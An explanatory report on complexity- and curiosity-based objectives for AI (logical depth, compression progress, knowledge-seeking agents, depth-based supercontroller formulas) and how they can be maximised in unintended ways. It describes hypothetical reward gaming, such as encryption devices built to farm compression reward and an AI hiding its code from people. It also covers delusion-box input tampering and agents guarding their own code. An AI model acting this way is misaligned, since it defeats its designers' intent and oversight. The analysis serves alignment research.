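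The deepest arrangement would be the result of the longest computation that fits into the available matter and has no shortcut. Bennett describes a program that produces a very deep string of N digits. It simulates every computation of fewer than about 2^N steps, then prints the first string of N digits that those computations hardly ever produce. The string is deep, but it records only the search that found it. The program would need an impossible amount of time and memory, so no real system could reach this extreme. Smaller computations could be just as pointless, and more memory would still allow greater depth, because Bennett estimates that each extra bit of memory doubles the greatest possible depth.

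People score higher on depth than on entropy because living things carry evidence of a very long evolution, but so do many other things. Bennett counts fossils, books and dead bodies as complex, and says a single DNA molecule contains signs of the history that produced it. He once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel and suggested that it made the ground almost as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer. Asked to compare the pull-tab with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". If he is right, a world that kept the pull-tab and lost the civilisation could score almost as well as one that kept both. He allowed that the gap might be larger if depth were measured on a computer that can do only one thing at a time.

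Copies add almost nothing to depth. A flask with one bacterium is far deeper than a flask with none, but filling it with that bacterium's descendants makes it only slightly deeper. Rewarding depth would therefore remove the paperclip maximiser's reason to make endless copies, but a second living thing of the same kind would also count for very little. Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another, so a designer could score only what a system adds to, for instance, the record of human history.

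Sophistication and effective complexity have stranger maxima. A string whose effective complexity is close to its length must have a Kolmogorov complexity close to its length, so no compressor could shorten it much, and it would look like noise. Ay and colleagues prove that above a certain threshold of effective complexity, a string must have an astronomically large depth. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the scale of this depth with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time any program of a given length can run before it stops, which eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. A world at the maximum would be full of real structure that no person or machine could find.

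Epiplexity at least requires patterns that some observer can learn. Human writing scored highest among the kinds of data that Finzi and colleagues compared, so a world with people in it would probably score fairly well. But epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of what it is about, so an endless supply of invented games might score higher than a library. We don't know what the true maximum looks like. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as data gets longer, but they establish only very slow growth and give no example.

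An agent could also raise epiplexity by changing what the observer knows. When Finzi and colleagues hid a few starting cells from a model learning rule 30, the model had to work them out, and epiplexity rose. It also rose when they put the final position of each chess game before the moves, though the games were the same. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. An AI rewarded for the epiplexity of what people see would therefore have a reason to hide its code from them.

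None of this makes the measures less suitable for their original purposes. Bennett wanted to describe how nature organises itself, and Finzi and colleagues want to help engineers choose training data, where epiplexity is only a search rule.

### The slow growth law

Depth grows slowly, which looks useful for safety. Bennett's *slow growth law* holds that a fast process cannot turn shallow things into deep ones, except with low probability if the process involves chance. For example, a flask of sterile broth will not quickly turn into bacteria, even though thermodynamics permits it. If someone adds a single bacterium, the broth fills with bacteria quickly, because that bacterium already contains most of the depth.

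The law rules out the easiest way to cheat. An AI can fill a disk with noise in minutes, but to make something deep from shallow material it has to run a long computation or find something that already contains the result of one. Bennett proves the law only approximately. The result allows for differences in how long computers take to do the same task, and it becomes reliable only for strings longer than a few thousand bits.

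The law limits how fast depth can rise, but it doesn't prevent depth from falling. Bacteria that have just died are probably still deep, but they become shallow again when they decay into carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances. Bennett guessed that little depth is ever destroyed, because deep things leave traces on their surroundings, but those traces wouldn't preserve the bacteria. The limit is in steps of computation rather than years, so a faster computer can produce depth sooner. The computation also doesn't need to have any value.

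A system's depth score also depends on whether an inspector measures its parts together or separately. Take a deep string x and a random string r of the same length, and make a third string y that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Both r and y look like coin flips, and each is almost certainly shallow. Together they are deep, because anyone with both can recover x at once. An inspector who scored two halves of a system separately could miss all its depth, and would see a sudden jump when the halves were combined.

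### An early trial with visual complexity

In *How to Pick Strawberries Safely*, Buckley, O'Hare and Collier (2022) rewarded a learning agent for the visual complexity of its surroundings, hoping that the agent would preserve what was already there. The title refers to Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which an AI levels cities to grow more strawberries.

Researchers trained a neural network to compress pictures and rebuild them, and used the activity inside it to score each picture's complexity. An agent played a simplified war game in which it chose a unit to send into each battle. After a win, the program drew new buildings and units on the next plot of land, and after a loss it cleared a plot. Across 250 training sessions for each kind of reward, agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as agents told directly whether they had won each battle, and faster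 than agents rewarded only at the end. In the longest games, they also did better than agents rewarded for a simple count of the different pixel values. When the researchers replaced the battles with balancing a pole on a cart, and represented success with the same kind of pictures, rewarding the pixel count worked better than rewarding visual complexity.

Visual complexity tracked success because the game drew more buildings whenever the agent was winning. Buckley and colleagues accept that their measure suits only settings in which success means building things up. The agent could not draw noise on the screen or knock down something valuable to make room for something more intricate, so the experiment did not test whether rewarding complexity avoids the failures of fixed goals. The researchers expected their network to exclude noise because it cannot rebuild a noisy picture accurately.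 But their formula adds up the entropy inside the network and has no term for how accurately it rebuilds the picture.

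## Does rewarding learning avoid those extremes?

A reward for complexity can favour noise or pointless computation because it depends on the state of the world and not on whether anyone learns from it. Researchers who study curiosity in machines have tried rewarding learning instead. Their rewards are moving-reward objectives, since an experience stops earning reward once the learner has learned what it can from it.

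### The noisy television

The simplest version rewards *prediction error*. The agent has a model that predicts what it will see next, and it earns more when the prediction is worse. In bits, the reward for an observation x is

surprise(x) = log₂ [1/P(x)]

where P(x) is the probability that the model gave to x beforehand. An agent that knows a corridor perfectly earns nothing there, so it has a reason to go and look at something else.

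Rewarding prediction error fails if the agent finds a television showing static. Suppose the screen has 64 squares, each black or white at random. Even the best possible model gives each pattern a probability of 1 in 2^64, so every frame earns the agent a reward of 64 bits, however long it has been watching. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same weakness, because nearly every frame is new. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain, prediction error doesn't distinguish uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't.

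Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote about this problem in 1991. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites their work for the name "noisy-TV problem". A later remedy trains several models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. After training on enough static, all the models should predict even odds for every square, so their predictions no longer disagree.

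*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes another remedy, Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. Static earns no reward under this rule, because the expected error is 64 bits both before and after learning. The idea comes partly from evidence that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. Even so, the paper describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. One difficulty is that a real agent has to estimate its progress from limited observations. Its error on static will rise and fall by chance, and if the agent is rewarded for the falls but not penalized for the rises, it will again earn reward for watching static.

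### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's own proposal is to reward *compression progress*, which is how much shorter a learner's description of its past data becomes after it learns. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) describes the aim as a reward for creating or discovering surprising patterns that allow better prediction or compression. Moshe Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the formula:

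progress = C(p(t), h(t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(t+1))

Here h(t+1) is everything the agent has observed up to time t+1, and p(t) is the program it used at time t to compress its history. C is the number of bits it needs to store that history with a given program. Both terms cover the same history, so receiving more data earns the agent nothing unless it finds a better program.

The table shows the reward an agent would get from three streams of a million bits each. In the last stream, each coin toss appears twice.

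| Stream | Bits to store it before learning | Bits to store it after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, pattern already known | About 30 | About 30 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Coin tosses, each recorded twice, pattern not yet noticed | 1,000,000 | About 500,000 | About 500,000 |

The third stream rewards the agent only once, when it notices the repetition. After that, each bit of doubled tosses takes half a bit to encode, and there is nothing left to discover. Schmidhuber gave the example of a robot in a dark room at the 2009 Singularity Summit, as reported in The New Atlantis (2009). The room is boring because it is completely compressible and nothing changes, while music gives the robot more bits and more chances to find a shorter description of them.

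C has to include the length of the program itself, because plain learning progress can reward memorising noise. A large neural network could memorise a recording of a million coin tosses, reducing its prediction error on that recording from a million bits to zero. But its weights would then take about a million more bits to describe, so the total length would stay the same and compression progress would be zero.

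The formula also shows what an agent would have to do to earn the most. Over the agent's whole life, most of the terms cancel. Apart from the fixed length of its starting program, they leave

total reward = (cost of each observation when it arrived, added up) − (cost of the whole history at the end)

The agent never needs much more than a million bits to store a new million-bit observation, because it can always store the observation as it is. The total reward is therefore highest when everything the agent sees looks like noise at first and later turns out to be simple. Science sometimes follows this pattern, but there are easier ways to produce it.

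### The encryption objection

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* recounts an exchange after Schmidhuber's talk. By this account, Schmidhuber had proposed the gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected it to motivate the AI to pursue science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build devices that generate secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, and then reveal the keys.

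Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key and encrypts a million zeros. The output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. The device then reveals the key. The agent replaces the million bits with the key and a brief instruction to encrypt a million zeros, about 300 bits in total, and earns about 999,700 bits of compression progress. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

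For comparison, an astronomer's notebook with 10,000 sightings of planets, each recorded as two 20-bit angles, contains 400,000 bits. A law of planetary motion predicts all but the last 5 bits of each angle, which are measurement error. It therefore saves about 300,000 bits, minus the few thousand needed to write down the law and the orbits. At ten sightings a night, the observations take 1,000 nights, while a device that produces a million bits a second earns over three times as much reward in its first second.

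The law would earn more reward for an agent with more data. If the notebook were a thousand times longer, the law would save about 300 million bits, but the device would match that in five minutes. A grander theory couldn't do much better than the device, because the total reward can't be much more than the number of bits the agent receives, and the device already turns 99.97% of them into reward. Observations of the natural world nearly always contain some noise that no theory can remove.

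This is another case of divergence, and tests could easily miss it. An agent too weak to build the device might do best by studying astronomy, so its behaviour during development would support the designer's expectations. Arbital also suggests that people tend to overlook options like decrypting zeros all day because they search for plans that appeal to them.

### Attempts to repair the reward

One reply is that an agent with enough computing power would have nothing to learn from the key. It could store the first 300 bits of the stream and a short program that tries every key until one reproduces them. That description is about as short as the key. Looks makes this reply to Steve Rayhawk's version of the objection, in which the agent looks up the seed of a pseudo-random generator.

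A small penalty for computing time makes little difference. Looks considers a rule that penalizes a program by one bit each time its running time doubles. For a sequence of 2ⁿ bits made from an n-bit seed, the agent then gains only about log₂ n bits by learning the seed. By the same calculation, the reward for a million-bit stream with a 256-bit key falls from nearly a million bits to a few hundred.

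But no real agent could carry out the search. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys. In *The whole universe can't search 500 bits*, Omohundro (2014) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 10^51 operations a second. Even at one key per operation, that computer would need over a billion billion years to try them all. The agent can write down the search program, but it can't check that the program reproduces the stream, so it still has to store a million bits. Looks concedes that compression progress was meant for agents with limited computing power, which cannot search for the seed.

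Faster computers don't solve the problem either. By Lloyd's figures, the whole visible universe has had time for about 10^122 operations, which is too few to try every 500-bit key. The device could switch to 512-bit keys, and the agent would lose only 256 bits of reward per round.

A designer could instead reduce the reward each time the agent finds the same kind of structure. If the reward halves after every round, a device that always encrypts zeros can never yield more than about two million bits in total. But the agent can rebuild the device to use a different cipher each time. Even if describing each new cipher took 5,000 bits, the agent would keep over 99% of the reward. The designer could treat all ciphers as one kind, but a rule broad enough to cover every device with a hidden key might also cover much of science. For example, a short table for reading the genetic code also made a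 large amount of apparently irregular data simpler.

Looks prefers to weight the data so that the agent is rewarded for progress on books or pictures of faces but not on pseudo-random sequences. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical, and thinks human curiosity works in a similar way. An agent could get round the weights by generating pictures of faces in which a secret key determines every freckle and strand of hair. The pictures would look like faces from the start, and the key would still make them much easier to compress. To rule this out, someone would have to say which facts about faces are worth knowing.

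A rule against rewarding anything the agent built itself would exclude the device, but it would also exclude paintings, experiments and mathematical constructions. Schmidhuber's theory was meant to reward creating patterns as well as discovering them. The agent might also get around the rule by having someone else build the device.

These examples fit a pattern that Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy, in which penalizing one bad option leaves a similar one with the highest score. They don't prove that every repair must fail. But the repairs that limit the device most also bring in a person's judgement about which patterns matter, which compression progress was supposed to make unnecessary.

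### Agents that seek knowledge

Another line of work defines learning in terms of belief. Laurent Orseau introduced *knowledge-seeking agents* in 2011 and developed a second version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2013. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for demonstrating such agents, recommends studying them partly because they don't depend on an arbitrary reward signal. Its argument is that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the possible environments and their initial probabilities.

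The agent begins with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities after every observation and plans its actions to learn as much as possible by a set time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two versions. Orseau's original *entropy-seeking* agent wants observations that it finds hard to predict. The later *information-seeking* agent wants observations that reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in:

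information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Before the first toss, it expects heads with probability 3/4. The toss is worth 0.81 bits to the entropy-seeking agent, which counts all of its uncertainty about the result. It is worth 0.31 bits on average to the information-seeking agent, because heads makes the two-headed coin only somewhat more likely, while tails proves the coin is fair. After tails has come up, every later toss is worth one bit to the entropy-seeking agent and nothing to the information-seeking agent.

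The entropy-seeking agent therefore still has the noisy-television problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that it works badly in environments with chance events, because noise distracts it from finding out which environment it is in. In computable environments without chance events, both versions eventually come as close as possible to the best behaviour for gathering knowledge.

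An ideal information-seeking agent would also gain little from the encryption device. The only thing it doesn't know is the key, so it can learn at most 256 bits from a round, however long the stream is. With unlimited computing power, it could work out the key from the first few hundred bits and would learn nothing from the later announcement. If one of its hypotheses is that the device picks keys by tossing coins, it should soon accept that hypothesis, and each new key would then be no more useful to it than any other coin tosses.

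That protection depends on considering every environment a program could compute. These agents do so because they follow the design of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent, but no computer can run AIXI exactly. A practical version has to estimate its information gain with a limited model. If that model treats the encrypted stream as noise until the key arrives, revealing the key may look like an enormous gain in knowledge.

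### The delusion box

An agent that wants high scores may find it easier to tamper with its senses than to change the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its inputs with any it chooses. The paper compares four kinds of agent: those that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions, or knowledge.

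LessWrong's *delusion box* explains why the reward-seeking agent would use the box. Everything that agent cares about reaches it through its inputs, so it can set them to show the highest possible reward and ignore what happens outside. An agent that wants accurate predictions can choose an input that never changes, which is easy to predict. For a knowledge-seeking agent, that input is as dull as Schmidhuber's dark room, because seeing what it told the box to show doesn't help it work out which environment it is in.

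Ring and Orseau then made the agent's program part of the environment, so that the environment could read and rewrite it. They found that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves as if its only task were to keep its code intact. Once it controls its own inputs, damage to its code is the main thing that can still lower its reward. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as its designers would expect.

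The result covers a particular kind of self-deception and assumes an ideal agent that values knowledge about its actual environment and can foresee what the box would do to its inputs. An entropy-seeking agent might still use a box that contained a source of random noise. A real agent with limited computing power might put the encryption device in its box, although strictly speaking this wouldn't be a delusion, because the agent would be right about both the zeros and the key.

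If engineers calculate an agent's learning progress and pass the result to an ordinary reinforcement-learning system as a reward, the system may also come to pursue the number rather than the learning it was meant to measure. It would then resemble Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent.

"As expected" also means only that the agent keeps seeking knowledge, whatever it does to get it. More telescopes would always help such an agent learn more, so the argument about entrenchment still applies.

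### Predicting what will be interesting

A more practical drawback of compression progress is that the agent finds out how much it has learned only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study how to choose what to learn in advance, and define interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect from putting more effort into something. This depends on both the new object and what the learner already knows, so a page of notation may interest a mathematician and look like noise to someone else.

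They ask whether past progress is a good guide to future progress. In their mathematical version, the learner looks for models of some data, starting with the simplest. A breakthrough is a model that shortens the total description. If the most recent breakthrough came from a model m bits long and the learner has now considered all models shorter than t bits, then t − m is the *stagnation length*. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two of the three assumptions they examine,

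probability of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another breakthrough. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs make almost no difference, whereas many practical methods give most weight to the size of the latest improvement. The formula is only approximate, and the error in its exponent grows with the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits of data, that logarithm is about 20, so the learner can infer very little from a stagnation length of 10.

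The three assumptions are about which data the world is likely to contain. Under the *length prior*, the data is like random bits typed by a monkey, and shorter strings are more likely. Under the *algorithmic prior*, the monkey types a program that outputs the data, so strings with short programs are more likely. The *speed prior* also favours programs that finish quickly.

Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the learner has considered every model shorter than 200 bits. If there is another breakthrough, the expected saving is about 2 bits under the length prior and about 400 bits under the algorithmic prior. A breakthrough is also about 800 times more likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times greater, though after a long stagnation it is tiny under both. Under the speed prior, the chance of a breakthrough is close to zero, because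 that prior implies that the learner would already have found any shorter description.

The proofs use the Busy Beaver function, so most of their running times are too long for any physical computer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran experiments on three simple systems that can in principle compute anything a computer can. They ran every program up to a set length for up to 100,000 steps. This came to about 120 million programs for a family of string-rewriting rules, 34 million for a cellular automaton and 2.3 billion for a minimal programming language. When several programs produced the same output, the researchers could see how the shortest available description shrank as they allowed more time. In all three systems, the average remaining progress declined as the time since the last improvement grew. Results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

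Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of prior. They also ignore what the data is about, which an experienced learner would also use. In subjects such as biology, where one discovery tends to lead to another, they expect the whole history of progress to be a better guide than the latest breakthrough alone. They haven't yet described such a world formally.

The encryption device also reveals a gap between the theory and a real learner. In the theory, a short description counts as available if some program of that length can produce the data in the time allowed, even if the learner could not find it. By that standard the encrypted zeros are simple from the beginning, because a program containing the key can print them in well under a second. Revealing the key therefore produces no progress in the theory, but a real learner makes nearly a million bits of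 progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the theoretical limit, but encryption is designed to keep anyone without the key far from it.

They advise tracking how recently the learner made substantial progress. This is sensible for choosing among existing datasets, where a bad choice wastes some computing time and people can drop the dataset. But an agent that could build the encryption device would always have made progress within the last few seconds, so under the same rule it would keep going back for another key. Someone reviewing its choices would quickly notice the problem. However, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Position* that truly open-ended learning must be fully autonomous, and they call for moving away from having people filter what a system learns from.

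## What happened when one complexity objective was proposed and revised?

Rewards for complexity or learning don't refer to people, so people survive only if they happen to raise the score. A designer could try to fix this by writing humanity into the formula. In September 2014, sbenthall, a user of the online forum LessWrong, tried this in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, after hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley. Commenters attacked the idea, and sbenthall changed the formula twice during the discussion, then defended the final version in a sequel, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*.

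### A future that builds on humanity's

The proposal concerns a *supercontroller*, a hypothetical machine with unlimited power to optimise some function of what it perceives. The author wanted a function that would stop such a machine from ending human history.

The idea is to treat history as a very long computation. Biological and cultural evolution did an enormous amount of work to produce human DNA, psychology and institutions. A good future would carry that work on, and a bad one would throw it away. To measure the work, sbenthall used logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to run. The formulas have four parts:

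- h is a description of humanity at a given moment, including its biology, culture and technology, and perhaps its whole recorded history.
- u is a description of the universe at some later time.
- D(u) is the depth of u, or the time needed to compute it from scratch.
- D(u/h) is the time needed to compute u for a machine that already has h. The slash inside the brackets means "given".

Suppose that computing h from scratch takes 1,000 units of time, and that a civilisation then continues from h for another 2,000. D(u) is 3,000, and D(u/h) is 2,000 because having h saves the first 1,000 units. In another future, a machine wipes out humanity, keeps no record of it, and spends 3,000 units solving unrelated puzzles. D(u) is again 3,000, but D(u/h) is also 3,000 because h doesn't help compute this world. These calculations assume that depths add up. The author made the same assumption but warned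 that it might be wrong.

### The original ratio

The first formula was

ratio = D(u/h) / D(u)

The objective was meant to favour futures that are deep when computed from human history but not especially deep otherwise. In the first post, the author called it very conservative and expected it to penalise any computation that didn't depend on human history, perhaps to the point of "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life".

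In fact it does the reverse, giving the civilisation in the example a score of 2,000/3,000, or 0.67, and the puzzle-solving world without people a score of 1. Any world to which human history is irrelevant, including a world of paperclips, scores about 1 because h doesn't make it faster to compute.

The commenters didn't see this at first. One of them, Manfred, asked why the best world should contain people at all. He suggested that the machine could overwrite a human brain with a program for solving logic puzzles, or make its neurons fire in a pattern that records how long computer programs run before they stop. The author replied that this would increase the denominator, D(u), and so lower the score. But a puzzle solver that doesn't use h increases the numerator just as much.

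Manfred accepted the reply and suggested a world in which people stay alive as parts of a computer, each carrying out a small step of a calculation. The author named it the "Universal Chinese Turing Factory", partly after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them. According to sbenthall, the factory's results might be deep, but little of that depth would come from human involvement. The formula would instead favour a "Montessori World", where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition and humanity itself is the algorithm.

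Manfred saw no reason why the depth of the two worlds should differ predictably. Depth counts computational steps, and a miserable person can carry out as many as a happy one. While describing the Montessori World, the author had also begun to suspect a mistake in the mathematics.

### The amended ratio

The first repair added the depth of h to the top of the fraction:

amended ratio = [D(h) + D(u/h)] / D(u)

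The author apparently wanted to give credit for what humanity had already achieved. The author appealed to Bennett's slow growth law, reasoning that if deep things can't come quickly from shallow ones, depth should build up over time.

The revised objective also fails. The civilisation now scores (1,000 + 2,000)/3,000, or 1, but the puzzle solver scores (1,000 + 3,000)/3,000, or 1.33. A shallow world scores far higher. If the machine destroys every trace of humanity and leaves a heap of paperclips with a depth of 10, the score is (1,000 + 10)/10, or 101.

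Nobody in the thread worked through these cases. Manfred raised a different problem, based on the *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message it hides. If a spy scrambles a deep message with the pad, the result is shallow by itself but deep to anyone who has the pad. The deep string combined with random digits, in the discussion of slow growth, is a similar case.

A supercontroller could use human data as the pad. Manfred suggested that it might hide the results of long computations in a human-shaped object, as changes that look like noise to anyone without the original blueprint. D(u/h) could then be much larger than D(u), and both ratios could become very large, although the author had said that the original ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

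In reply, sbenthall argued that h is not like a pad, because a pad is random and shallow while human history is deep. For a deep string w, the author suggested a rough rule:

D(x) > D(x/w) > D(x) − D(w)

Having w helps in computing x, but it can't save more time than w took to compute. The distinction between h and a pad is less clear than the reply suggests. A detailed description of humanity would be deep, but it would also contain a vast number of accidental details, such as each person's exact mutations, which could serve as a pad.

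Even so, the author agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formulas, and restated the aim as finding universes in which h is responsible for as much of the total depth as possible. Minimising D(u/h) alone might flatten the world into something shallow. The next suggestion was

difference = D(u) − D(u/h)

which the author described as "like the opposite of what I originally proposed".

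### The difference formula

The difference is the computing time saved by knowing h. The civilisation scores 1,000 and the puzzle solver without a record scores 0. A world of deep messages hidden with human data scores below zero, because h makes it look deeper. The new formula therefore avoids rewarding the puzzle solver and the one-time pad.

The sequel defends the objective by comparing two timelines. In Q, the processes that produced humanity continue for another couple of thousand years. In R, crystal formations cover the earth and power the production of grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines that spreads through the galaxy. The author picks a moment from each timeline so that D(u) is the same at both. A computer that starts from h can reach the moment in Q quickly. In R the machines have overwritten everything human, so starting from h saves almost no computing time and the score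 falls towards zero.

One commenter objected that R is also a product of human history, since humans built the supercontroller. The author answered that depth depends only on the most efficient way of computing R. If some other process could produce the same goo faster, the goo's human origin does not affect its depth.

The formula was meant only to keep humanity in existence, not to prevent minor harms such as stubbed toes. Its author, sbenthall, hoped to look for something better among the formulas that pass this test. Yudkowsky had argued that no short formula can contain everything people value. In reply, sbenthall said that this one does, because human values are somewhere in h along with everything else about us.

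A variant in the sequel replaces the shortest running time with a weighted average over many programs. The author thought this would slightly favour futures that continue any process already under way in h. The author's example of such a process was *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

Commenters soon found new problems. One pointed out that physics and human brains are very inefficient computers, so the quickest route from one state of the world to another would almost certainly bypass them. The author suggested measuring depth on a computer that simulates physics, so that no faster computer would be available, and was willing to have brains moved to more efficient hardware.

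Another commenter claimed that the formula hashes h over and over (*key stretching*) and tiles the universe with the result. A *hash function* scrambles data into a short string of fixed length. A second critic agreed, and explained that a universe can be much easier to compute from h without using anything interesting about h. The author objected that hashing once and tiling the result would limit the universe's depth. The critic replied that the machine would keep hashing instead of literally tiling. The author remained unconvinced, partly because the outcome depends on whether the hashed data is random.

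Both sides were partly right. If an ordinary hash reduced h to 256 bits, a program could start from those bits and generate everything after them, so having h would save almost no time and the score would be near zero. But the machine could use a scrambler that keeps all the information in h, such as a cipher applied repeatedly to the whole description with a known key. If this takes 200 units and has no shortcut, the result takes 1,200 units to compute from scratch and 200 from h. The difference is 1,000, the same as for the living civilisation, even though nobody could recognise anything human in the result.

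### Why not simply order the machine to preserve h?

Another objection was that the formula adds little beyond h. It gives the machine a reason to preserve whatever the programmers put into h, but they could instead tell the machine directly not to let h cease to exist.

The author thought a direct order would be harder to write, because someone would first have to specify what is essential about humanity. The formula needs only a description of everything that might matter, which would include the essential parts. The commenter replied that the direct order could use the same broad description. The formula adds only a definition of "cease to exist", which is a small gain compared with the difficulty of describing h. It also creates a new risk that the machine will concentrate on parts of h that nobody cares about.

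Another commenter pointed out that the programmers would have to supply h before the machine could act. Anyone who could say what a full description of humanity requires would already be well on the way to specifying human values. The two then disagreed about whether people could correct a faulty h if the machine gained power slowly.

### Does a sealed archive do as well as a civilisation?

The objection about h raises the question of what the formula requires beyond keeping a copy. One commenter in the first thread imagined robots that scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a maximum-security vault, kill every living person and start again. The author replied that starting again would waste humanity's computational gains. The author also compared safe storage to freezing sick patients until a cure exists, and said this would still count as maintaining human existence.

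A commenter on the sequel proposed putting people in stasis pods while the machine got on with something else. Its example was superheating the moon, which the author dismissed because heat adds entropy and not depth. But the author then offered a stronger version, with humanity frozen and the machine making "fractal grey goo", and guessed that D(u/h) would be about D(u) − D(h). Putting that guess into the formula gives

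D(u) − [D(u) − D(h)] = D(h)

so a frozen humanity surrounded by goo would score the full depth of h. By the author's own rough rule, no world can score more.

The calculation below, which is new to this report, takes this further under three assumptions. First, each world except the last keeps an exact record of h that a computer can read out quickly. Second, the computer that defines depth takes one step at a time. Third, the shortest description of a world with such a record produces h first and then everything else, so D(u) = D(h) + D(u/h). As before, D(h) is 1,000.

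| World | D(u) | D(u/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living civilisation that keeps the record | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| People used as computer parts, record kept | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sealed archive and nobody alive | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sealed archive beside a huge puzzle solver | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Puzzle solver with no record | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the archive gets exactly the same score as the civilisation. The formula penalises losing the record, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone is alive. The comparison between Q and R did not reveal this because R destroys the record along with the people.

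On a parallel computer, the huge puzzle solver could run while h was being computed, so having h would save almost no time and that world's score would drop to about zero. The archive alone would still score the same as the civilisation.

The figures are approximate, and small errors could change which world scores higher. Once risk is included, the archive would probably have the higher expected score. Suppose the record has a 99.9% chance of surviving in the archive and a 99% chance with a living civilisation, which might damage or rewrite it. If either world would score 1,000 with the record intact, a machine that maximises its expected score would compare 999 with 990 and choose the archive.

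One possible repair in the first post is to replace h with a newer description as history goes on. If the civilisation's next 2,000 units became part of h, the highest possible score would rise to 3,000, and the old archive could no longer reach it. But a machine could get the same increase by adding its puzzle solutions to the human record, unless someone decided which additions counted as human.

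### How much the failed repairs prove

sbenthall's difference formula answered the main counterexamples known at the time, but critics soon found others. This is better evidence about this way of searching for a formula than about complexity itself. One person proposed three main formulas within a month, mostly by intuition. The critics argued from examples, some of which they never worked out. None of them tried to prove that every such formula must fail, so a better one might exist.

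The method gives little assurance, though, because it finds only the bad worlds that somebody thinks of. In the first thread, sbenthall accepted that people's favourite futures would probably score fairly high on the original ratio but not highest. A commenter replied that the same is true of a machine that sends out flying cameras to count smiling people, and asked how the formula would rank a future in which someone stubs a toe against one in which they don't. If the formula couldn't reliably rank those two correctly, nobody could test it on a weak AI by checking whether people's lives improved.

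The author thought this missed the point, since humanity survives even though people stub their toes. The commenter thought preserving humanity was the harder problem, because the formula would have to rank a world with people above every alternative a powerful intelligence might come up with.

Manfred urged the author to build a toy model and prove, without any "obvious" assumptions, that the formula would preserve values or at least the existence of an agent. The author agreed that this was needed, but in the sequel again argued from intuition and left the mathematics for another post. Even a very small model would have helped, because the error in the original ratio shows up as soon as anyone assigns numbers to two possible worlds. Instead, the error remained through several rounds of argument about brains and factories.

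## Would the most complex or interesting world be a good one for people?

The objectives described so far failed mainly because something worthless could score as highly as a civilisation. A better formula might fix that, but even with a perfect measure, people would still have to decide whether they wanted the world with the highest score. That is an ethical question, and two ideas with similar names tend to make it confusing.

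### Complexity of value and the value of complexity

Arbital's argument against short formulas is based on *complexity of value*, the claim that what people want takes a long description. Arbital adds *fragility of value*, the claim that leaving a small piece out of the description may lose almost all the value. In its example, an AI has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and creates none of the value, because the missing bytes specified that somebody has to be conscious of the happiness. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, compares this to getting nine of a phone number's ten digits right, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

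Arbital also describes a designer who asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the designer explains more, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person inside a simulation. The designer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and later what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

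The *value of complexity* is the claim that complex things are good and that more complex things are better. It comes close to contradicting the claim that human values have no short description. If an AI needed only the instruction "Make the world as complex as possible", human values would have a short description after all. One commenter on the Arbital entry thinks people are nowhere near ready to commit irrevocably to a single written goal, and can see only one exception, "some sort of extropian complexity-maximizing view". Extropians were technological optimists who wanted intelligence and order to keep expanding.

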